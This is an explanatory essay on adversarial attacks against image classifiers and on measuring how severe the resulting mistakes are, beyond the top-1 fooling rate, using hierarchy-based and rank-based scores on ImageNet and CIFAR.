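# Measuring the severity of adversarial attacks on image classifiers beyond the top-1 fooling rate

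## What an adversarial attack does and what the fooling rate counts

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in deep neural networks more than a decade ago. Researchers have since published hundreds of attacks, which they usually rank by fooling rate, the share of test images on which an attack changes the classifier's answer. The fooling rate measures how often an attack works, but not how bad the new answer is. Misclassifying a beagle as a foxhound counts the same as misclassifying it as a truck. The severity of a mistake is how bad it is on a chosen scale.

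### From an image to a ranked list

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, commonly scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes this list through its layers and ends with one score per class, the logit. A last function, softmax, turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

By convention, p_i is the probability that the image belongs to class i. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so sorting the logits or the probabilities gives the same ranking of classes, from most to least probable. The model's label for the image is the class ranked first. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as C(x) = argmax_i F(x)_i, where F(x) is the full list of probabilities for image x. The "top-1" in "top-1 fooling rate" means that the rate uses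 only this label. In a model with 1,000 classes, it ignores the other 999 places in the ranking, which also hold information, such as which alternatives came close.

An attack adds a perturbation δ to the clean image x. The pre-attack label is the class the model ranks first for x, and the post-attack label is the class it ranks first for x + δ. If the two labels differ, the attack has caused a flip. Without a limit on δ, an attacker could cause a flip by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a lorry, so attackers bound the size of δ with a norm, usually L0, L2 or L∞. L0 counts the pixels that change, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit of ε therefore allows every value in the image to change by up to ε.

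Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which gives steps of 1/255, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value shift by up to eight steps. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested limits from 2/255, which they describe as near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which is clearly visible. The norm is a convenient stand-in for "looks the same", but Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

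### Four ways to count a success

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, define the fooling rate over N images as

FR = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ pre-attack label(i) ≠ post-attack label(i) ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if it does not. The true label appears nowhere in the formula. If the model misread an image from the start, moving it to another wrong class counts as a success, and so does moving it to the right one.

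Other papers compare the post-attack label with the true label. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of all attacked images that the model misclassifies. An image that the model already misclassified before the attack then counts as a success even if the attack has no effect on it. A third version avoids this by counting errors only among the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

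An example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 640 of those. The attack also changes the predicted label of 120 of the 200 images the model already had wrong, ten of them to the correct class. The fooling rate is (640 + 120)/1,000, or 76 per cent. The error rate over all images is (640 + 190)/1,000, or 83 per cent, and the success rate among initially correct images is 640/800, or 80 per cent. Papers use "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" loosely, so readers have to check which measure is meant. The three rates are equal when the model initially classifies every test image correctly, as in the experiments of Mopuri and colleagues, who used 10,000 such images.

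The choice of which inputs to count can change the fooling rate considerably. Curl and colleagues count every input that a model misclassifies after perturbation, and they ran models with ImageNet weights on medical images without retraining them for the medical classes. Such models may well misclassify most of the images before any attack. The reported success rates of 99.5 per cent and above for vision transformers (a newer family of image models) under direct attack are therefore hard to attribute to the attacks alone.

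Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, or one minus the error rate over all images. In the made-up case it is 17 per cent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported robust accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Their best model scored 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and over 89 per cent on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Such figures are upper bounds, because a better attack might find a damaging change that the tested ones missed.

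The fourth count is for targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a class t in advance. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines targeted success as the share of attacked images that the model assigns to t, so any other wrong label counts as a failure. The result depends heavily on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. This is the only count that depends on which wrong label the model gives, and it records only whether that label is t.

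### What each attack optimises

A fixed-budget attack tries to maximize the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, while keeping the perturbation δ within a fixed limit ε. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class y. This loss rises as p_y falls, even after the label has flipped. A minimum-change attack instead searches for the smallest δ that flips the label, and does not try to raise the loss beyond that point.

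The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is the simplest fixed-budget attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

with J the loss and θ the model's weights. The stock illustration, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints, is a panda that turns into a gibbon, at 99.3 per cent confidence, after a change of ε = 0.007.

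Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, pulling the image back inside the permitted region after each step. It uses the same budget and loss as FGSM, which is its one-step case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is their main evidence that PGD gets close to the highest loss any gradient-based attack could reach.

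PGD also has a least-likely-class version, which Mopuri and colleagues list as I-FGSM-LL. Its small steps lower the loss for the class that the model ranked least likely. This attack still has a fixed budget, but it is targeted, whereas the loss in plain FGSM and PGD increases as the true class's probability falls, whichever class replaces it.

DeepFool is a minimum-change attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest r, in L2, such that C(x + r) ≠ C(x). For a linear classifier the answer is exact. If f_k is the score of class k, w_k its weights, and 0 marks the current class, the boundary with class k lies at distance

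|f_k − f_0| / ‖w_k − w_0‖

and the best perturbation goes straight to the nearest boundary. A deep network is not linear, so the algorithm approximates it as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes; a final stretch of 2 per cent carries the image across. The resulting changes are tiny. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of that period, they averaged 0.0019 of the image's own length, against 0.047 for FGSM with ε just large enough to cause errors on 90 per cent of images.

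The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has the same aim but reaches it through a penalty. *DASH*, a recent paper on combining attacks, gives the untargeted form as minimising

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i + κ)

where Z are the logits of the attacked image. The first term is the size of the change and the second is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, with c setting the balance between them. At the usual setting, κ = 0, the second term vanishes as soon as a rival draws level, and from then on only a smaller δ can improve the score. A positive κ makes the attack carry on until the rival leads by that margin. Carlini and Wagner's own experiments were all targeted, on the ground that an untargeted attack is strictly the weaker of the two.

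All of these compute a new δ for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern v, within a fixed budget, that causes a flip on most images it is added to. The original algorithm (UAP), as Mopuri and colleagues describe it, goes through a set of images, adds up the DeepFool step for each, and regularly projects the sum back within the budget. It thus builds a fixed-budget attack from minimum-change steps. A later variant, GD-UAP, needs no images and chooses v to increase the activations in the network's layers. The fooling rate is almost part of the definition of a universal perturbation, because v counts as universal only if its probability of causing a flip exceeds some threshold. Researchers estimate that probability with the fooling rate on a finite test set, as *BackWeak* (2025) notes.

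The fooling rate is much less informative for a minimum-change attack, because with no cap on δ, a good search nearly always finds a change that flips the label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports 100 per cent success on all 11 networks tested, with CW among the attacks, so it compares the networks by the average size of the change.

### ImageNet and its dogs

Much of the work on severity uses the 1,000-class subset of ImageNet from the ILSVRC recognition contest. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a hierarchy that places each English word meaning under a more general one. For example, a beagle is a hound, a hound is a dog, and a dog is, some levels up, an animal. Standard training does not use this hierarchy. The model has 1,000 separate outputs, and cross-entropy penalises labelling a beagle "foxhound" as much as labelling it "truck" if the probability of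 "beagle" is the same in both cases.

The tree is also lopsided. Mopuri and colleagues put dogs at 12 per cent of the categories, and their analysis of dogs covers 117 breeds. Many dog owners could not tell some of these breeds apart, which is one reason to suspect that a fair number of label flips matter little. A test set with ten well-separated classes, such as CIFAR-10, has far fewer similar classes for an attack to flip a label to.

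### Why the number persists

Even so, the fooling rate remains the main measure. In an August 2025 survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo and colleagues call attack success rate "the primary metric" for classifiers and state that, for untargeted attacks, it does not matter which incorrect class results. They also recommend measuring whether an attack transfers to other models and whether people can see it, but neither measures how wrong the answer is. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark scores more than a hundred attacks by success rate under a common perturbation limit of 16/255. *DASH* reports success rate alongside three measures of image quality.

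Curl and colleagues object to yes-or-no scoring because it omits the strength and visibility of the perturbation. The measures they add describe the attacked image and give no further information about the label the classifier assigns to it.

There are decent reasons to report the fooling rate. It takes one line of code and needs only two labels per image. It doesn't require deciding which mistakes are harmful, on which a carmaker and a photo-album company would disagree. It also makes models and attacks easy to compare. In Wang and colleagues' tests, I-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, fooled the network used to build the perturbations on 99.6 per cent of images and a vision transformer on 7.5 per cent. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, study how metal reflectors placed around a vehicle can mislead a radar classifier. They report an average fooling rate of 69.1 per cent for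 optimised positions and 7.4 per cent for random ones. They add that such rates are comparable only between attacks with the same constraints, which digital attacks usually share and physical ones usually do not.

Before criticising the measure, Mopuri and colleagues grant that every flip is also equally a failure in principle, because a robust system should not change its answer at all when someone adds faint noise. Counting flips would be enough if robust accuracy were close to 100 per cent. But models still fail on a large share of attacked images, so anyone deploying one will want to know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

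Their illustration uses a photograph of a mixing bowl, which GoogLeNet labels correctly. Seven attacks each change the label. DeepFool changes it to "eggnog", a drink that ImageNet's photographs typically show in a bowl-like container. Other attacks produce "thimble", which has a similar shape to the bowl, "wine bottle", or "wool" and "viaduct", which look nothing like the picture. The fooling rate formula counts each of the seven attacks as 1.

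## When a changed label means little

The argument against relying on the fooling rate alone has three premises: the rate does not depend on which new label an attack produces, attacks differ systematically in the labels they produce, and those differences matter for the decisions people base on the rate. The first is true by definition, because the rate uses the post-attack label only to check whether the answer has changed. The other two depend on how attacks and models behave, and either could be false.

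A small calculation shows why the argument needs both. Give every flip a severity between 0 and 1, and give an image whose label survives the attack a 0. The average damage per image is then

damage = fooling rate × average severity of a flip

Ranking attacks by fooling rate gives the same order as ranking them by damage if every attack's flips have the same average severity, but the order can differ if they don't. Suppose attack A flips 90 per cent of images with an average severity of 0.2 per flip, while attack B flips 60 per cent with an average severity of 0.5. A does 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 units of damage per image and B does 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so B does more damage despite its lower fooling rate.

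### The labels that different attacks produce

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made an early version of this complaint in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They thought attacks that only raise the loss on the correct class were good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and distinct. On ImageNet, the same attacks could produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore proposed the least-likely-class attack, which might change the label from dog to aeroplane. On this view, the attacker's choice of objective largely determines how different the new label is from the correct one.

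Later counts support this for attacks with very different objectives. DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary, almost always changes the label to the model's second choice. By contrast, when Mopuri and colleagues added a single universal perturbation (UAP) to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, GoogLeNet's predictions covered only 17 per cent of the available classes. The model assigned images of every kind to a limited set of "sink" classes.

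*Almost for Free* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The attack passes images through a 5 × 5 filter tuned on 1,000 examples without a target class. At the milder of two settings, 39.1 per cent of successful attacks on a ResNet (a common family of image classifiers) produced the label "window screen". An even spread over the 1,000 classes would give each 0.1 per cent. At the harsher setting, the most common labels were "swing", with 20.1 per cent, and "mountain bike", with 10.4 per cent. The two settings had none of their five most common labels in common, so adjusting an attack's strength can change the typical mistake.

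Even CIFAR-10, which Kurakin and his co-authors thought exempt from the problem, has pairs of classes that classifiers often confuse. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked models trained to resist perturbations and averaged their confusion matrices, which record how often images of each class receive each label. Most errors fell within a few pairs. Some pairs are close in meaning, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Others, such as plane and ship or deer and frog, mainly share a background.

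### Where transferred attacks land

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger count, 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one model to another. The study started from 19,025 validation images that seven models all classified correctly. Five of the models were convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two were vision transformers. Each attack used PGD or CW to perturb an image against one model, and the study then checked whether any of the other six changed its prediction. An attacker who cannot see inside the target system must rely on this kind of transfer. The attacks transferred in about 18 per cent of the possible combinations of image, attack and pair of models.

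Of these, 71.1 per cent were assigned to a class that the second model had already ranked in its top five for the clean image, and 59.6 per cent to one in its top three. The correct class held first place, so a random draw from the other 999 classes would hit one of the remaining four in the top five 0.4 per cent of the time. The paper's text gives the top-five count as 215,717, but that is 74.6 per cent of the total. The count may be a typo for 205,717, which would be 71.1 per cent. The separate results for PGD (71.5 per cent) and CW (70.5 per cent) also fit the lower figure.

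Ozbulak and colleagues then used WordNet to check whether flips stay within a collection of related classes. By chance alone, more flips will stay within a large collection than a small one, so the raw percentages need a baseline. If a flip were equally likely to land on any of the 999 other classes, a canine image would stay among the 130 canine classes with probability 129/999, or 12.9 per cent. The last column of the table gives this baseline for each collection.

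| Collection | Classes | Flips that stay inside | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| Edible fruit | 10 | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Canines have the highest share of flips that stay within their own collection, but feline flips do so about 43 times as often as chance would predict, compared with under seven times for canines. Flips from the "mechanism" collection scatter almost at random, presumably because its members share a function but don't look much alike. Flips do cluster, but the degree varies a good deal with the kind of object, so the canine figure is a poor summary of the whole dataset.

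PGD and CW gave nearly the same results here, which complicates the claim that attacks differ systematically. When an attack changed the label of a canine image, the new label was also a canine 85.7 per cent of the time under PGD and 83.2 per cent under CW. The results were probably similar because the researchers ran both attacks in the same way. Their earlier paper, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), describes the procedure. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen class on the first model. After every step, the researchers checked whether the other models' predictions had changed, and they kept the smallest perturbation that worked. An attack's objective and stopping rule may affect the new label more than the choice of algorithm does.

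This procedure limits what the 71.1 per cent can show, because the attack targeted the first model but the errors are the second model's. If the second model had also chosen the random target class, its answer would hardly ever have been a top-five class. Most of the examples must therefore have changed the second model's answer to one of its own runners-up while pushing the first model towards a different class. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that transferred examples tend to cause the same mistake in both models. They also found different mistakes even between similar models and at any size of perturbation, so neither pattern can be assumed without a test.

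The stopping rule probably also favours nearby classes. An attack that stops at the first label change resembles a minimum-change attack, and the first boundary an image crosses is likely to be with a nearby class. The perturbation cap was generous at 38/255, above the 32/255 that Curl and colleagues describe as clearly visible. An attacker who used all of it might have moved the second model's prediction further from the true class.

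Ozbulak and colleagues reported in the earlier paper that, within the same cap, random noise or altered contrast changed at least one model's prediction for 9,615 of the 19,025 images, about half. The attacks transferred far more easily from these images than from the rest. Some of the 289,244 successes therefore had little to do with how good the attack was.

No one appears to have repeated this count on models released in 2025 or 2026, so whether the 71 per cent figure holds for current models is an open question. The nearest recent work is *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025), which tests five attacks on EfficientNetV2, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, all released by 2021. It uses language models to pick the target classes most and least similar in meaning to the original class. This gives reproducible easy and hard cases, but it cannot show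 which classes untargeted attacks produce.

### Attacked errors and ordinary errors

Uniform chance is a weak baseline because models confuse similar classes even without an attack. A better baseline is the mistakes they make on clean images. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) grouped 253 ImageNet classes into ten superclasses, such as birds, dogs and trucks. A ResNet-18 that only had to name the superclass was right on 96.5 per cent of clean images, while one that had to name the exact class was right on 71.2 per cent. These are two different networks, but their error rates suggest that only about one in eight ordinary errors puts an image in the wrong superclass.

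For dogs alone, the same calculation gives about 6 per cent. In the transfer experiment, 15 per cent of the canine images whose labels flipped received a label outside the canine collection. The comparison is loose because Wen and colleagues' models had far fewer wrong classes available, but it does not suggest that errors caused by attacks are milder than ordinary ones.

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) counted how many of the images a model got wrong were still placed in the right superclass, first without an attack and then under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They used CIFAR-10, with its classes grouped into two superclasses, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in twenty superclasses. They tested a standard model and two trained to resist attacks, one through adversarial training (which puts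 attacked images into the training data) and one through TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images.

| Images | Standard model | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 84.46% | 83.75% | 77.39% |
| CIFAR-10, under PGD | 80.00% | 75.56% | 77.14% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 33.71% | 35.57% | 34.84% |
| CIFAR-100, under PGD | 36.80% | 39.06% | 38.22% |

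The share of errors that leave the superclass is similar on clean and attacked images. This suggests that PGD makes a model err more often without making the typical error worse. This may be because PGD's loss does not depend on which class replaces the true one, so the replacement is often the class the model would have wrongly chosen on a difficult clean image. However, for the adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10, the share rises by half, from 16 to 24 per cent.

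The paper's accuracy results for CIFAR-100 fit this account less well. On clean images, the standard model's accuracy is 73.21 per cent for the exact class and 82.57 per cent for the superclass. It therefore misclassifies 26.79 per cent of images but keeps 9.36 per cent in the right superclass, so 34.9 per cent of its errors stay within the superclass, close to the 33.71 per cent in the table. Under PGD, the accuracies are 0.01 and 24.89 per cent, so only 24.9 per cent of errors stay within the superclass, well below the 36.80 per cent above. This share also falls under attack for the models with defences, from 27.0 to 20.9 per cent for adversarial training and from 24.6 to 20.2 per cent for TRADES. The two sets of results may come from different training runs. The standard model's superclass accuracy under PGD is unlikely to be a misprint, because it is also about 25 per cent in runs with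 50 to 200 steps. By these accuracies, PGD makes the typical CIFAR-100 error somewhat worse.

Untargeted PGD raises the share of all images that the standard CIFAR-100 model places in the wrong superclass from 17.4 per cent to 75.1 per cent. In the damage formula, the error rate almost quadruples and the average severity rises slightly, so the damage more than quadruples. Ma and colleagues conclude that an untargeted PGD image is "just as ineffective" as a clean one at degrading accuracy between superclasses, but this holds, at best, among the images the model misclassifies.

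*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) reports the same problem in ordinary classification. Several training methods meant to make mistakes less serious lowered the average severity largely by adding mild mistakes, while the number of serious ones stayed the same.

### The dog-breed test

Critics of the fooling rate usually cite ImageNet's many dog breeds as an example. Mopuri and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet using 800 validation images from the 117 breed classes and counted how often the predicted label changed from one breed to another. The share was high for attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. Universal perturbations also caused confusion between breeds, despite their sink classes. They concluded that strong attacks such as PGD reach fooling rates above 85 per cent by confusing models among similar categories that make up only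 about 12 per cent of the total.

The test cannot support that conclusion because it includes only images of dogs, and the fooling rate over the whole dataset also depends on the other images. If about 12 per cent of the dataset's test images show dogs, and the attack changes every one of their labels to another breed, they add 12 percentage points to the overall rate. For the overall rate to reach 85 per cent, at least 73 points would still have to come from images of other things.

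Flips from one canine class to another can be counted directly in the transfer experiment, though it used other models. There were 45,089, or 15.6 per cent of all the transferred examples. Canine images transferred more easily than most, making up 13 per cent of the source images but 18 per cent of the transferred examples. Even so, discarding every flip between canine classes would leave more than five-sixths of the successes. Averaging the fooling rate over classes, as Lemeire and colleagues do for radar images, would not reduce the weight of dogs, because each breed is its own class.

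A narrower version of the claim still holds: when PGD attacks a picture of a dog, the new label is usually another dog. The 84.6 per cent figure for canines is consistent with this. The top-five result, which covers the whole dataset, supports the broader worry about similar classes better than any evidence specific to dogs.

### When the new label also fits

Some label changes may not be mistakes. ImageNet gives each photograph one official label, even if the photograph shows several things, and some of its classes are hard to tell apart by eye. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts related classes into groups, including one of 31 toy dog classes and one of nine classes of pugs, boxers and bulldogs. Three classes, including the French bulldog, belong to both groups. Three other classes are the toy, miniature and standard poodle, which breeders separate by height.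 A close-up with nothing to show scale may lack the information needed to tell them apart, so an attack that changes "miniature poodle" to "toy poodle" may only replace one guess with another.

A changed label may also mean little when a photograph has more than one subject. Mopuri and colleagues describe a confusion between "yurt" and "alp", which they attribute to the sky and landscape around the tent. A picture of a yurt below a mountain arguably deserves both labels, in which case the new label is also correct.

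The official label may also be wrong, in which case a flip might correct it. This is unlikely in Ozbulak and colleagues' data, because all seven models would have had to predict the wrong label for the image to be selected. The selection is much less effective at excluding images with two true labels, because the models need only rank the same one first. Neither team had people check the new labels against the images, so the share of flips that give a defensible label is unknown. A study could measure it by showing raters each clean image with its post-attack label and asking whether the label applies. The top-five flips would be the obvious ones to check first.

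### The objection that every flip counts

A defender of the fooling rate can accept all of this and still argue that every changed label reveals a defect. The perturbation is too faint to change what the picture shows, so the correct answer stays the same. A model that changes its answer must be responding to something irrelevant, whether it relabels a beagle as a foxhound or as a truck. Researchers mostly use ImageNet to learn whether a training method produces stable models, and have no interest in the breeds themselves. For that purpose, a change between breeds is as good evidence as any other. This holds even if the new label is also true of the picture, since the noise is no reason to prefer it.

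Mild results under an untargeted attack are also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. The attack stops at a foxhound because its objective doesn't reward going further. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the mean squared change to the image needed to reach a chosen class with that needed to reach any wrong class. On its VegSeed dataset, the chosen class required 3.82 times as much on average at a resolution of 64 and 2.25 times as much at 400. Squared error exaggerates the difference, since a ratio of 2.25 means a perturbation only 1.5 times as strong. Even in the worst case at the higher resolution, the ratio of squared errors was about 3.1. An attacker who can cause a harmless flip can therefore often cause a harmful one with a moderately stronger perturbation. A later section describes how Ma and colleagues deliberately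 pushed nearly every image out of its superclass.

Confusing similar labels can still do harm. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a study of attacks that place misleading text in images, counts every misclassification because any of them could be harmful in a critical setting, such as when one road sign is read as another. The two signs are close in meaning and appearance, but a driver must respond to them differently. ImageNet has a collection of seven fungi that includes both "hen-of-the-woods", an edible mushroom, and "gyromitra", a poisonous one. Discounting flips within a collection is therefore a judgement about harm, and that judgement may be wrong.

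These points show that every flip reveals a fault, but not that counting faults is enough. Two models that each flip on 60 per cent of images have the same fooling rate, but if one confuses dog breeds and the other mistakes pedestrians for open road, fixing the second matters more. The argument that a harmless flip may hide the potential for a worse one is also a reason not to rely on the fooling rate. If an untargeted attack cannot reveal the worst possible error, its fooling rate cannot either, and finding that error requires tests aimed at harmful labels.

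Post-attack labels are useful even when only the fooling rate matters. Schwinn and colleagues noticed that untargeted attacks kept returning to the same few classes, so they rescaled the model's outputs and added random noise to them so that the attack would search in other directions. The new version lowered robust accuracy on all 19 models they tested, compared with the best of three earlier loss functions. The typical drop was about half a percentage point, but on one model robust accuracy fell from 21.3 to 7.5 per cent, which showed that the defence was much weaker than it had looked.

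Which side is right depends on what the number is for. Researchers who compare training methods for stability should count every flip. A severity score computed only over errors could mislead them, because extra mild mistakes can improve a model's score. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It builds trees of related categories into the training of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measures the resulting model's accuracy under three strong attacks, PGD, CW and AutoAttack.

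Anyone who ranks attacks by harm, or uses a fooling rate to predict problems in deployment, needs the post-attack labels, because a high rate may consist largely of swaps between similar classes. Mopuri and colleagues worry in particular that policymakers might conclude from a high rate that classifiers are cruder than they are. A hospital or carmaker choosing a model could also make the opposite mistake and be reassured by mild errors under an attack that was not designed to cause severe ones. To avoid this, it would have to name the confusions it cannot tolerate and test whether an attacker can produce them.

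## How far the old label falls and where the new one came from

An attack that changes the top label usually also reorders much of the model's ranked list of classes. The old label, ranked first on the clean image, may fall to second place or nearly to the bottom. The new label may have been ranked second before the attack, or near the bottom. Scores based on these positions are easy to compute because they need only the rankings before and after the attack, not a measure of how different the two classes are.

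### Four scores from two rankings

Mopuri and colleagues extend the fooling rate to any depth in the list. Their FR@K is the share of images on which the attack pushes the pre-attack label out of the K highest-ranked classes:

FR@K = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ pre-attack label(i) ∉ top-K post-attack labels(i) ]

FR@1 is the ordinary fooling rate. A larger K makes the condition harder to meet, so FR@K can only fall or stay level as K grows. FR@K at larger K matters when a product shows several guesses at once, as image search and commercial vision services do. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) gives these uses as the reason for attacking the top k.

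Off-by-one errors are common in descriptions of when an attack succeeds. Mopuri and colleagues write that a successful attack leaves at least K − 1 classes ahead of the old label, but a rank above K means at least K classes are ahead. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) describe success as a rank "larger than or equal to" k, which at k = 1 would count every image as a success. Their numerical example uses a strict inequality, which agrees with the formula above.

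The area under the curve reduces FR@K to one number. With C classes, it is the average of FR@K over every K from 1 to C − 1. An old label that ends at rank r counts as a success for K = 1, 2, …, r − 1 and as a failure after that, so it contributes (r − 1)/(C − 1). Averaging over images gives

area = (mean new rank of the old label − 1) / (C − 1)

The area under the complete curve is therefore the old label's mean rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The mean includes the images that the attack failed to flip, which contribute zero because the old label stays at rank 1.

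*FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu, 2019) had proposed two related scores a year earlier. Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the originally predicted label's rank after the attack. New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the newly predicted label's rank before the attack. Both are at least 2 whenever the attack changes the predicted label. The paper reports their means over misclassified images only. Zhang and colleagues' "interest class rank" resembles OLNR, but in an untargeted attack it tracks the true label instead of the predicted one, and it is averaged over all images.

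### Six classes and three attacks

Suppose a model ranks its six classes for one photograph as beagle, foxhound, basset, tabby, truck, bowl. Three attacks each change the label. "Swap" exchanges the top two classes. "Truck" puts truck first and beagle second. "Drop" puts foxhound first and moves beagle down to fifth. With one image, each FR@K is either 0 or 1.

| Attack | Ranking afterwards | FR@1 | FR@2 to FR@4 | FR@5 | Area | OLNR | NLOR |
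|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | foxhound, beagle, basset, tabby, truck, bowl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck | truck, beagle, foxhound, basset, tabby, bowl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Drop | foxhound, basset, tabby, truck, beagle, bowl | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |

The fooling rate is 1 in every row. FR@K, its area and OLNR are the same for Swap and Truck but different for Drop. NLOR is the same for Swap and Drop but different for Truck. No single metric separates all three attacks, but OLNR and NLOR together do.

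Which attack is worst depends on how the output is used. Truck is worst for an application that acts only on the first label, because no other attack turns a dog into a vehicle, yet its area score is the lowest possible for a flip. For a search engine that shows the top three labels, the worst is Drop, the only attack that removes "beagle" from the page.

### Reversed rankings on ResNet-152

Ganeshan and colleagues tested four attacks on 5,000 ImageNet-compatible images from a 2017 competition. Each attack ran for five steps with an L∞ limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Three were versions of PGD: plain PGD, PGD with the CW objective, and PGD aimed at the least likely class. The fourth was their own Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which distorts the network's internal activations (discussed in a later section). The results on ResNet-152 were as follows.

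| Attack | Fooling rate | Mean NLOR | Mean OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the CW objective | 99.60% | 5.12 | 21.84 |
| Plain PGD | 99.50% | 20.62 | 247.22 |
| FDA | 97.69% | 412.52 | 380.04 |
| Least-likely PGD | 88.15% | 593.64 | 89.58 |

Ranking the attacks by NLOR exactly reverses their order by fooling rate. The two attacks at the top of the table differ by 0.1 percentage points in fooling rate, but one leaves the old label at an average rank of 22 and the other at 247.

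Zhang and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in how each loss pushes the logits. In their three-class example, the true class has probability 0.64, the runner-up 0.29 and the last class 0.07. The gradient of the CW loss is (−1, 1, 0), so it lowers the true class and raises only the runner-up. The gradient of cross-entropy, the loss in plain PGD, is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07), so about four-fifths of the upward push goes to the runner-up. Both losses push towards a nearby new label, which fits the low NLOR in the table. But cross-entropy also raises the other classes a little, and many of them can then overtake the old label.

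The least-likely attack raises a class from the bottom of the list and is not designed to push the old label far down. Its NLOR is 594, whereas hitting the target every time would give 1,000. Since any other flip has an NLOR of at least 2, at most 59 per cent of the flips can have reached the least likely class, and five small steps were evidently too few for the rest.

Classes drawn at random from the 999 alternatives would have a mean old rank of 501. FDA's mean of 413 is fairly close to that, so its new labels depend only weakly on the model's original ranking. The paper's claim that FDA "invariably" produces highly unrelated classes is too strong, because the mean could be 413 even if many of the new labels originally ranked near the top.

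Ganeshan and colleagues also attacked a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that encourages similar logits for clean and attacked versions of an image. They ran five attack steps at the lower of two perturbation limits and ten at the higher.

| Attack and limit | Fooling rate | Mean NLOR | Mean OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, limit 8 | 85.04% | 22.28 | 77.55 |
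| FDA, limit 8 | 80.02% | 119.41 | 81.73 |
| Plain PGD, limit 16 | 96.99% | 41.51 | 302.03 |
| FDA, limit 16 | 94.28% | 259.78 | 241.43 |

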